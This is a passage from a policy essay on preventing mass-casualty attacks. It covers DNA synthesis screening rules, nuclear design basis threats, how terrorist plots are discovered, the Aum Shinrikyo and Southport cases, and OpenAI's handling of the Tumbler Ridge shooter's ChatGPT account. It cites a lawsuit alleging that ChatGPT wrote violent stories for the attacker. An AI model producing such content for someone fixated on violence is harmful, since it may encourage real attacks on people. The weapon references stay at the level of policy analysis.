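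The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is considerably stricter. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening systems and set standards for them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This last rule creates peer pressure, because a violation can now put colleagues' grants at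 risk, but it could also tempt an institution to keep quiet about a violation.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A future president could change it, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes several American biosecurity experts who welcome the policy but see gaps in its coverage. Among them, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening only one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, while Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a much heavier workload for institutions' biosafety officers.

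The technology itself looks more encouraging. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found that updated screening tools performed well against AI-altered sequences, but warned that developers will need new approaches as AI improves.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Companies that already screen have an obvious interest in making their rivals do the same. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports a similar appeal in June from scientists, security experts and former White House officials. Under a universal rule, knowing which suppliers are on the approved list would also be much less useful to an attacker.

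Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding duties for suppliers. The Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home would have little reason to change.

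### The case for norms

Defenders of norms can point out that colleagues notice things that no database contains. The Ivins case supports this, but it also shows that colleagues suspect innocent people and that officials may ignore a correct warning for years. Nobody knows how many insiders have given up a dangerous idea because a colleague asked an awkward question.

It is harder to show that the taboo against biological weapons has kept attempts rare. Most people regard these weapons with particular disgust, and attacks with them have been rare. But they are also hard to make and use, and most terrorists have found guns and bombs good enough. We would expect few attacks under either explanation, so we can't use their rarity to choose between them.

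The taboo against biological weapons did not prevent the largest known violation of the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned a great deal about it when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Many of the programme's staff were trained scientists, and the norms of their profession did not stop them when the state gave the orders and told them that the Americans were doing the same. The taboo may still have had some effect on how governments behaved, since the secrecy suggests that Soviet leaders thought an open violation would harm them.

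The claim that formal rules depend on people who believe in them has better support. Ivins could hide a leak because the institute relied on its scientists to report their own accidents, and the mistake at Dugway was discovered because a company that received a sample checked it and reported the problem. American suppliers screened DNA orders for well over a decade before the government set up a system to verify that they did. Without that work, NIST would have had far less to build on, and it will still depend on suppliers' staff to investigate an odd order rather than simply ship it.

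## Police work and counterterrorism: why states separate everyday crime from mass-casualty threats

Under government guidance, an American DNA supplier that thinks a customer may be planning an attack should call the FBI's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction rather than the local police. Many countries similarly leave everyday crime to ordinary police and assign threats that could kill many people to specialised agencies. These agencies depend on ordinary police and the public more than this division suggests, so it isn't necessarily an admission by governments that everyday defences can't cope with catastrophic misuse.

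### How the two tracks differ

Ordinary police work usually begins with a report. A burglary victim calls the police, who record the crime and investigate if there is a promising lead. American police solve only about one burglary in seven, and the public tolerates this, partly because insurers often pay for the stolen goods. A burglar who escapes will also probably burgle again, which gives the police another chance to catch him.

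Counterterrorism officers can't wait for someone to report a crime, because the first report may come after an attack. They start from a scenario, such as a bomb at a concert, and look for people who might be preparing it, some of whom have committed no offence. In Britain, the domestic intelligence agency, MI5, watches suspects, and a national police network, Counter Terrorism Policing, investigates and arrests them. Preparing an act of terrorism has been an offence in Britain since 2006, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so the police can intervene well before an attack.

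A British programme called Prevent tries to reach people earlier still. A teacher worried about a pupil can refer him to Prevent. If police judge that he might be drawn into terrorism, a local panel called Channel can offer him voluntary help such as mentoring. *Law Enforcement Intelligence* (Carter and Carter, 2012) reports that American police also moved towards prevention after 2001.

Even an agency that tries to prevent every attack has to choose whom to watch. In 2017 MI5 had about 3,000 people under active investigation and more than 20,000 whose cases it had closed. By a common estimate, watching one person around the clock takes up to 30 officers. Watching all 3,000 could have taken as many as 90,000, nearly three quarters of the police officers in England and Wales at the time. MI5 had closed its case on Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester that year. Counterterrorism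 agencies therefore ration their attention as ordinary police do, but they can't accept a steady rate of failure.

### The design basis threat

Nuclear security goes further in planning for attacks that have never happened. A *design basis threat* is an official description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, explains how to develop one in *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. A government first collects information about possible attackers and assesses their motives and capabilities. Officials turn this assessment into a threat statement, which site operators use to plan their guards, barriers and computer security. Officials review the statement as threats change.

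The design basis threat defines the attack that a reactor's owner must be able to stop, so the owner can't decide that armed guards aren't worth the money. If it describes eight attackers with rifles and explosives (an invented example, since the real numbers are secret), the owner must be able to stop all eight, even if nobody has ever attacked a reactor in that way. An insurer with no past claims to study might conclude that the guards are poor value.

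American rules have included design basis threats since 1979, and nuclear plants must defend against them with "high assurance", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The published outline describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and may have help from an insider. Before September 2001, by contrast, aviation officials had designed bag matching to stop bombers who wanted to live.

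The commission has also staged mock attacks on plants since 1991, and Congress required them at least every three years from 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2012). In the exercises before September 2001, the mock attackers could have caused serious damage at nearly half of the plants tested, even though the guards had months of notice. These exercises get round the shortage of real attacks by letting guards fail, learn and try again without anyone dying.

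But exercises produce little evidence. If the commission tests 18 sites in a year and the guards win every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The exercises also test guards only against the kind of attacker that officials have imagined.

Officials base these assumed attackers on real incidents. In February 1993 an intruder drove through a gate at Three Mile Island, and later that month terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The commission added vehicle bombs to the design basis threat the next year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* recounts how the commission enlarged the assumed attacking force after September 2001. In 2007 the commission added attacks by several teams from different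 directions. In both cases it learned mainly from attacks on other kinds of target, so it could improve reactor security without waiting for a disaster at a reactor.

A design basis threat also has an upper limit. American plant owners don't have to repel a foreign army, and the 2007 rule left defence against hijacked airliners mainly to other parts of government. Somebody has to set the limit, and owners have an interest in a low one because they pay for the guards.

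In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted to let plant owners run the mock attacks by 2028, with commission staff observing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) says the new inspection programme will keep its basic goals and use about half the resources. In June the commission also proposed replacing many detailed security rules with broader performance standards. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the old rules reflected past threats and technologies, but the Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim is to save owners money.

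Some of the old rules may well be wasteful. But owners who test their own security have a reason to make the tests easy, and after decades without a serious attack, any guard force looks too expensive. A government can set a security standard before any losses occur, but it may struggle to maintain that standard if none follow.

### How investigators discover terrorist plots

If specialists alone discovered nearly all terrorist plots, everyday defences would add little. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, including only those that aimed to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Eighteen plots went ahead and the authorities foiled the other 68. The study used news reports, court records and other public sources to find out who had supplied the first clue to each foiled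 plot.

| Source of the first clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | 20 | 29% |
| Members of the public | 20 | 29% |
| State and local police | 15 | 22% |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 | 19% |

Law enforcement and the public supplied the first clue in 55 cases, or 81 per cent. This is the study's best-known result, but it overstates the contribution of everyday defences because it includes work by the FBI's own counterterrorism investigators. Local police and the public supplied the first clue in 35 cases, or 51 per cent. In 12 cases (18 per cent), the first clue came from a criminal investigation with no known link to terrorism. Half of those investigations concerned crimes that terrorists often commit while preparing, such as robbery and counterfeiting. In the other half, officers came across the plot unexpectedly, for example during a traffic stop.

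Strom and colleagues also warn that public sources probably undercount the work of intelligence agencies. If those agencies had secretly foiled another 30 plots, the share of foiled plots first discovered through law enforcement or the public would fall from 81 to 56 per cent. Only seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, too few to show how investigators would discover the attacks that could kill the most people.

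In half of the foiled plots, the first clue wasn't enough to justify a full investigation until investigators had searched, watched or questioned someone, or found a link to another case. A patrol officer who finds a list of targets in a car needs somewhere to send it and someone with time to follow it up. Authorities had early clues to seven of the 18 plots that went ahead, but didn't pursue them fully in four of those cases.

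Other studies support this conclusion. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, concluded that the authorities usually stop plots with precise information about particular people, most often from domestic police and security work on the ground, rather than through exceptional analysis of scattered data. Peter Bergen and colleagues (2014) examined the cases of 225 people the United States had accused of jihadist terrorism. Informants, tips and targeted intelligence work started most of the investigations, while the government's bulk collection of telephone records helped to start at most 1.8 per cent. The START figures for 2023 to 2025 are consistent with these findings.

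All these studies begin with plots, so they leave out the useless tips. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that the FBI had logged about 108,000 possible terrorist threats and suspicious incidents in a little over three years. These led to some 600 investigations, or about one for every 180 reports, and many of the investigations presumably came to nothing. The public can supply the clue that stops an attack, but only if someone is paid to read all the reports, including the great majority that lead to no investigation.

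### Whether methods against ordinary crime work on terrorists

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman argued in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006) that governments should treat terrorism much more like other crime. They recommended *situational crime prevention*, which makes a crime harder to commit instead of trying to change or catch the people who might commit it. For example, a steering lock makes a car harder to steal, whoever the thief is.

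Clarke and Newman divide a terrorist's opportunities into four parts: targets, weapons, everyday tools such as vehicles and false papers, and social conditions that make attacks easier. The police can list the steps one kind of attack requires and look for the cheapest one to block. For a truck bomb, that might mean controls on fertiliser, checks on lorry hire or bollards outside the building. Clarke and Newman also suggest scoring targets on features such as how exposed and crowded they are, so that a city protects the most attractive ones first.

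There is good evidence that people who are denied one target or method don't always switch to another, even when they are highly motivated. This weakens the critics' reply that a determined attacker will choose another target or weapon. In the 1960s and 1970s Britain replaced its poisonous household gas with a safer kind. Clarke and Pat Mayhew (1988) showed that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975 as gas suicides almost disappeared. Many people who could no longer use gas evidently did not turn to another method. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures against crime. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26 per cent of their observations, and signs that nearby places had also become safer in 27 per cent.

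Terrorist organisations may be better at switching methods, since they can plan for years and share what they learn. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased as metal detectors reduced hijackings, and that assassinations rose after the United States fortified its embassies.

A barrier can be worthwhile even if some attackers switch to other targets or methods, provided the new attacks are no worse than the old ones. If a barrier prevents 100 attacks that would each have killed five people, but 25 of the attackers switch, it saves lives overall as long as the new attacks kill fewer than 20 people each on average. Among burglaries, the worst loss is rarely hundreds of times the average, so a measure that moves a quarter of them elsewhere is almost certainly worthwhile. Terrorist attacks vary far more in severity. If just one of the 25 attackers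 switched to a method that killed 1,000 people, the barrier would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

Clarke and Newman's approach also requires detailed knowledge of how people commit a particular crime. The police have that knowledge for car theft and, after decades of attacks around the world, for truck bombs, but they have much less for biological attacks. The approach still avoids some of the sceptic's objections, because a locked door or a control on materials doesn't depend on refunds or on an attacker who cares about his reputation. It supports using barriers from everyday crime prevention against terrorists, but it doesn't support tolerating some failures.

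### The hijackers' traffic stops

Police stopped four of the September 2001 hijackers for traffic offences in the six months before the attacks. Three of them, Atta, Hanjour and Jarrah, each later piloted one of the planes.

| Hijacker | Date in 2001 | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nawaf al-Hazmi | 1 April | Oklahoma | Tickets for speeding and not wearing a seat belt |
| Mohamed Atta | 26 April | Florida | Citation for driving without a licence |
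| Mohamed Atta | 5 July | Florida | Warning for speeding |
| Hani Hanjour | 1 August | Virginia | Speeding ticket |
| Ziad Jarrah | 9 September | Maryland | Speeding ticket |

Even an alert officer probably couldn't have prevented the attacks when stopping Hanjour or Jarrah, since no agency had identified either man as a terrorist. People who cite these stops as proof that the attacks were preventable have a better case with Atta. He had missed a court date for the April offence, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest, but the officer who stopped him in July didn't know about it. An arrest would probably have led to a fine, though it might also have prompted questions about his immigration status.

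The stop in Oklahoma was the best opportunity. The CIA had learned by March 2000 that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles after meeting other al-Qaeda members in Malaysia, but nobody added him to a watch list until late August 2001. Even if the CIA had added him at once, the Oklahoma trooper would not have seen his name, because traffic police had no access to the list. Everyday policing worked normally, but the specialist agencies held the information that would have made the stop important. Strom and colleagues' list of missed clues to the September 2001 attacks includes no traffic stops, only failures by the CIA and the FBI to share or pursue information.

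The government has since closed much of this gap. In 2003 it set up a centre to combine its terrorist watch lists, and a police officer who checks a driver's name can now learn of a match and call the centre for advice. By 2017 the combined list included about 1.2 million people, nearly all of them foreigners. A list that long is more likely than a shorter one to include a future attacker like al-Hazmi, but a match on it is much weaker evidence that the driver is dangerous.

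### Aum Shinrikyo's earlier crimes

The police knew of only minor offences by the hijackers, but Aum Shinrikyo had committed several murders before it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In November 1989 members of the sect killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. The police treated the case as a disappearance, even though there was an Aum badge in the family's flat. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. Eight people died, one of them in 2008. The police at first suspected that victim's husband, Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had reported the attack.

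By late 1994 police had found traces of sarin by-products in soil near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji, but several things held them back. Different regional forces had jurisdiction over the murders, the gas attack and the compound. Aum was a registered religion, and the police were wary of seeming to persecute it. Japan also had no law that specifically banned making sarin. Each force had part of the evidence, and no agency was responsible for assessing whether a religious sect might be preparing a chemical attack on a city.

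An ordinary crime finally led the police to act against Aum. On 28 February 1995 members of the sect kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had fled the group, from a Tokyo street, and he died the next day. Investigators traced the hired van to a follower, and because the kidnapping had happened in Tokyo, the city's large police force could take charge. It planned to raid Aum's buildings on 22 March. The sect's leaders expected a raid and, hoping to disrupt it, had members release sarin on five subway trains on 20 March. The attack killed 14 people and injured thousands.

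The kidnapping investigation achieved in three weeks what the soil samples had not in months, which is good evidence for everyday police work. But it came too late, and the prospect of a raid helped trigger the attack.

It may also have made the attack less deadly. Aum had destroyed most of its sarin in January, after a newspaper reported the soil samples, and its chemists made the subway batch in a hurry, at only about 30 per cent purity. The sect had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, so it might have killed far more people if it had chosen when to attack, although the plant had never worked properly.

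### Southport and the Prevent programme

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He killed three girls and injured eight other children and two adults. The public inquiry's findings describe someone neither track took responsibility for.

The chronology in the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report volume 1* starts to look alarming in October 2019, when the attacker was 13. He told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill another pupil, and he admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times. His school expelled him. His new school found that he was researching American school shootings and referred him to Prevent on 5 December. Six days later he took a hockey stick and a kitchen knife to his old school to look for the boy he wanted to kill, and attacked another pupil with the stick.

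| Referral to Prevent | What worried the school | Why officers closed the case |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Carrying a knife, violent searches and worsening behaviour | No terrorism concerns; other agencies were supporting him |
| February 2021 | Instagram posts praising the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi | The posts did not suggest an extremist ideology |
| April 2021 | Material thought to relate to a London Bridge attack, and discussions about the IRA and Israel | No extreme views; the class had been discussing current affairs |

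Prevent officers were looking for people who might be drawn into terrorism, and the Southport attacker had no clear ideology. But Prevent's remit doesn't fully explain why they didn't send his case to a Channel panel. According to the Southport Inquiry (2026), they should have done so all three times he was referred, given the information they should have had. Counter Terrorism Policing North West (2025) accepted that its officers should have sought advice from a specialist hub that could have helped them understand his mental health.

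The local services had their own reasons for passing him on. The neighbourhood police considered Prevent the lead agency once the school had made a referral. Social workers focused on dangers to the boy, because the child protection system exists mainly to protect children from harm. The arrangements for monitoring violent offenders mostly covered people with serious convictions. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Adrian Fulford, called the result a "merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'".

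The clearest missed opportunity came on 17 March 2022, when police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two trainee constables who dealt with him knew very little of his history and treated the incident as a mental health problem. The inquiry concluded that officers who understood his past would have arrested him and probably searched his home. A search would have found castor beans, which he had bought to make ricin, and an al-Qaeda training manual on his computer. As in several of the plots that Strom and colleagues studied, ordinary police had found a dangerous person through an everyday incident, but this time nobody connected him with the earlier warnings.

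Fulford thinks it highly likely that suitable arrangements from December 2019 would have prevented the attack. He also blames the parents, who knew in the final week that their son had been collecting weapons and told nobody. His case is strong, even allowing for hindsight, because the boy had already carried out a premeditated attack and admitted that he wanted to kill.

*The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* compares the case with the 2021 shootings in Plymouth, where officials had also judged that the future attacker was not a terrorism risk because he lacked a clear ideology.

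Fulford recommended that the inquiry's second phase consider making one agency or structure responsible for young people who pose a high risk of serious harm, and introducing a risk assessment shared by all the services. In July 2026 the government agreed with all 67 of his recommendations. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) announces a taskforce on extreme violence without an ideology. Senior police must now approve the closure of any repeat referral to Prevent. The government also plans to make it an offence to plan a mass-casualty attack whatever the motive, which would remove one of the oddest differences between the ordinary policing and counterterrorism tracks. The inquiry's second report is due in spring 2027.

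A wider remit would bring in many more harmless people. Prevent received about 8,800 referrals in the year to March 2025, and officials recorded no ideology in more than half of them. An agency responsible for every teenager fascinated by violence would have to decide which of them to ignore. Because mass attacks are so rare, it would still make some terrible mistakes, but it would at least know that it was responsible for those decisions.

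### What separation achieves and what it costs

Sceptics of everyday defences can point to the unusual things governments let counterterrorism agencies do. These agencies may watch people who have committed no crime and spend heavily for decades even if no attack occurs. Governments would hardly allow this if they thought that reports, arrests and compensation were enough. The existence of separate agencies doesn't itself prove that everyday mechanisms are inadequate. Police forces also have separate squads for murder and fraud, because specialists get better with practice. AI developers also treat catastrophic threats differently, protecting their models more strictly against biological weapons than against spam.

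Separation helps protect work on mass-casualty threats from losing resources to more frequent crimes. A police chief with 500 burglaries to solve and no terrorist attacks will be tempted to move counterterrorism officers to the burglaries, which is harder if those officers belong to a separate agency with its own budget. Separation can also help keep secrets. A suspect who knows that MI5 is watching him will change his behaviour, and people planning to attack a nuclear site would benefit from knowing how many guards it has.

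But secrecy also keeps information from people who could use it, as it kept al-Hazmi's name from the Oklahoma trooper. Agencies can reduce this problem with shared watch lists and joint teams, though each extra person who can see a secret might leak it. In the Southport case, by contrast, much of the important information wasn't secret. The agencies lost it because they assumed that someone else was dealing with the boy.

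Trying to prevent every failure is also very expensive. Mueller and Stewart estimated that the United States spent over $1 trillion extra on domestic security in the decade after September 2001, or about $100 billion a year. If we value a life at $10 million and ignore other damage, that spending would have to save 10,000 lives a year to be worthwhile. Conventional terrorism almost certainly wouldn't have killed that many Americans. But the spending would also be worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of an attack killing 500,000 people by two percentage points. The case for it therefore depends heavily on how likely the largest attacks are, which nobody knows.

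Intrusion can also damage the everyday sources that specialists need. After 2001 the New York Police Department set up a unit that secretly mapped Muslim neighbourhoods, and its officers listened to conversations in cafés and shops. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit's work had not produced a single terrorism lead in his six years in charge of the department's intelligence division. The department closed the unit in 2014. In the study by Strom and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the foiled plots were discovered through tips from the public and informants. The researchers warned that profiling people by race or religion would endanger the trust that such tips depend on.

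## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an AI company's abuse team meets a future attacker

About eight months before a school shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's staff reviewed the future attacker's ChatGPT account and closed it. The American company had some of the most worrying evidence before the shooting, and the police had never seen it. In the Southport case, several public agencies had each known part of the attacker's history.

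On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) counts eight victims. Reports of nine deaths include the attacker. Police first announced ten deaths and corrected the figure the next day.

### What OpenAI did in June 2025

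Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister describing how the company had handled the attacker's accounts (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged one account in June 2025. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the company's rules, and OpenAI banned the account. The reviewers also considered telling the police, but did not because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave the police details of that account too.

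OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the process worked by April 2026. Software scans what users write and do for signs of rule-breaking. Trained staff review the flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A small share of cases gets a more detailed investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Banned users can appeal.

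The first stage worked in June 2025, when software and reviewers enforcing ordinary rules about violent content picked out someone among hundreds of millions of users who went on to commit a massacre. Supporters of everyday defences predict this kind of success. But one example doesn't show how often the system finds such people, and OpenAI's separate system for catching banned users who return missed the attacker's second account.

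### Why a ban works better against spammers

Abuse teams developed their methods against people who do their damage through an account. If a company closes a spammer's account, the spam stops until he opens another. A gunman does his damage outside the account. Closing it ends any help he was getting from the chatbot, which may matter, but he still has his weapons and his reasons for using them. The company also loses its best evidence of what he is thinking.

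Banned users who return are also a much smaller problem when the offence is spam than when it is planned violence. If one spammer in ten gets back in, the ban has still removed most of the spam. But a single return by a user who may be planning a massacre can defeat the purpose of the ban, and if the company fails to connect the new account with the old one, its reviewers won't have the earlier warning.

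Leaving the account open isn't clearly better than banning it. The company would knowingly serve someone it considers dangerous, and its staff can't search a house or take away a gun if the messages get worse. Police officers sometimes leave a suspect free to watch him, but they can arrest him when he starts to act. A ban makes more sense together with a referral, because someone who can intervene then knows about the person when the company stops watching.

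There are also responses between a ban and a call to the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact it could notify if they seemed to need support. These measures are closer to what a school's threat assessment team does, but they work only for people who have linked an account or chosen a contact in advance. Relatives may also keep quiet, as the Southport attacker's parents did, or be in danger themselves, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed her mother first.

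### A threshold that required an imminent attack

The reviewers' judgement in June 2025 may have been correct by their own standard. The attack came about eight months later, so it probably wasn't imminent when they read the messages. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's 2025 account of its monitoring described a similar standard, under which a reviewer could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. Such a rule works well for a man who writes that he is driving to his ex-wife's house with a rifle, but badly for someone who spends months moving from fantasy to planning.

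It also requires details, such as a time and place, that few of the attackers in the U.S. Secret Service's study had given. A company that waits for a target, a weapon and a date will therefore miss most attackers who disclose something, although it will also leave many harmless people alone.

It is hard to know what the police would have done with a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said after the shooting that officers had visited the family's home several times over concerns about the attacker's mental health. They had also seized guns there about two years earlier and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to look again at the guns, because violent messages are a different kind of evidence from a mental health call. But the Southport attacker's three referrals did not prevent his attack, and officers could have treated this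 one as another mental health problem.

### What OpenAI has changed

O'Leary's letter announced or confirmed several changes. OpenAI's criteria for referring users to police no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police to avoid delays in referrals, and to get better at detecting banned users who return. It also said it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it applied the new criteria.

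That last statement is plausible, but the people who made it knew what the user had gone on to do, and that knowledge makes ambiguous messages look like evidence of a plan. OpenAI could test the claim by removing the identifying details from the June 2025 file, mixing it with several hundred other violent conversations and giving them all to reviewers who didn't know which file was the attacker's. The test would also show how many of the other users the reviewers wanted to refer.

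According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter, so the work began before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria can apply them to accounts it has already banned as well as to new ones. Her letter does not mention a review of past bans. Such a review would take a lot of work, though less than reading new conversations, because software and staff have already narrowed the group to people who broke the rules on violence.

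OpenAI has also kept the words "imminent and credible" in its standard. It now accepts less explicit evidence of an imminent attack, but the standard still doesn't clearly cover a dangerous person who has no plans to attack soon. If the company would refer the June 2025 account today, its staff must be interpreting "imminent" quite loosely.

In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a conversation in which someone appears fixated on seriously hurting another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. These measures could deny a future attacker some encouragement, but they have the same limitation as a ban unless staff also look at why the conversations ended.

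### What 200 referrals can and can't show

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times, and it said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't disclose the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of users and conversations the referrals came from.

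Without those numbers, the same total could come from an excellent system or a terrible one. Suppose two companies each make 200 referrals in a quarter:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged for violence | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Referrals to the police | 200 | 200 |
| Referred users who would have attacked someone | 20 | 1 |
| Flagged users who will attack but whom nobody referred | 2 | 30 |

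Company A refers 200 people, including 20 of the 22 future attackers it flags. Company B also refers 200 people, but they include only one of the 31 future attackers it flags, and the other 199 would not have attacked anyone. If the companies announced only their total referrals, they would look the same. A rise to 400 would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that reviewers had become better at spotting danger, that they had become more nervous, or that more people were using the product.

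No company could fill in the whole table, because nobody knows what a person would have done if the police hadn't visited. But companies can count flags and referrals, and police forces could tell them whether a referral led to an arrest, a weapons seizure, an offer of help or nothing. Whenever the police name a mass attacker, a company can also check whether that person had an account, whether its software flagged it and what the reviewers decided. OpenAI did this after Tumbler Ridge. If every large developer did it after every mass attack and published the totals, outsiders would gradually learn what share of known attackers the systems missed, although the totals would still leave out the attacks that referrals had prevented.

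OpenAI already publishes exact figures on some other contacts with the authorities. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Those reports average about 63,000 a quarter, some 300 times the number of violence referrals. Reporting child abuse material is easier in one respect, because a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next. The material is itself illegal, and US law requires companies to report it when they find it.

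OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company says the report will include data and anonymised examples, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing particular statistics, such as referrals by country or the number of bans.

### A disputed arrest in Brazil

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news reports. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other describes a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry.

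The police held the man for 54 days. He left custody on 13 August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer says the man is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

If that is true, it is a serious criticism. A message that looks like a plan on its own may look like part of a story or an argument once the reader sees what came before it. The replies might also strengthen the case against him. Either way, investigators need both sides of the conversation, and sending them would take OpenAI almost no effort.

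The possible mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. If the accusation is wrong, keeping a father away from his son for a few weeks while investigators check it does real harm, but many people would accept that to protect an eight-year-old. Holding an innocent man for 54 days is much worse. OpenAI did not decide how long to hold him, but a company that refers people to police forces around the world can't assume that they will all show the same restraint.

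The case is also weak support for the third-quarter figure because of its dates. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been detained around 20 June, and OpenAI made the referral before the quarter began. Neither of the linked cases resembles a planned school shooting. They suggest that referrals may help against stalking and threats to family members, which is a good reason to make them, but they are little evidence that referrals help against mass attacks.

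### How low the threshold should be

The case for reporting more people rests on how much harm an attack does. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *r* the chance that telling the police prevents it, *L* the harm the attack would do, and *c* the cost of a referral. Telling the police makes sense when *prL* is greater than *c*. If we value eight lives at $80 million, assume that the police prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about, and put the cost of a referral at $10,000, then a referral is justified when *p* is above 1 in 800. A reviewer would be unlikely to call a 1 in 800 risk credible and imminent, so by this calculation OpenAI's old standard was much too strict for mass shootings.

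Reviewers can't tell a risk of 1 in 800 from a risk of 1 in 80,000. Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate test flags mostly harmless people. OpenAI's reviewers face the same problem as Charles Whitman's psychiatrist, who had often heard similar remarks from other students. But the reviewers deal with far more people, including novelists, frightened teenagers and people who are briefly angry.

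The $10,000 may also be too low. It might cover a few days of police time, but a visit by armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can end in that person's death. Someone wrongly referred could lose a job or custody of a child, and the harm would be worse in a country where the police persecute dissidents or minorities. If *c* were $200,000, the threshold would rise to 1 in 40.

Privacy matters for safety as well as for its own sake. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some of them want help to stop thinking about violence. If they expect a visit from the police, some will say nothing, and the company will lose both the warning and the chance to direct them to a doctor. This is more worrying if, as Peterson and colleagues suggest, leakage is often a cry for help.

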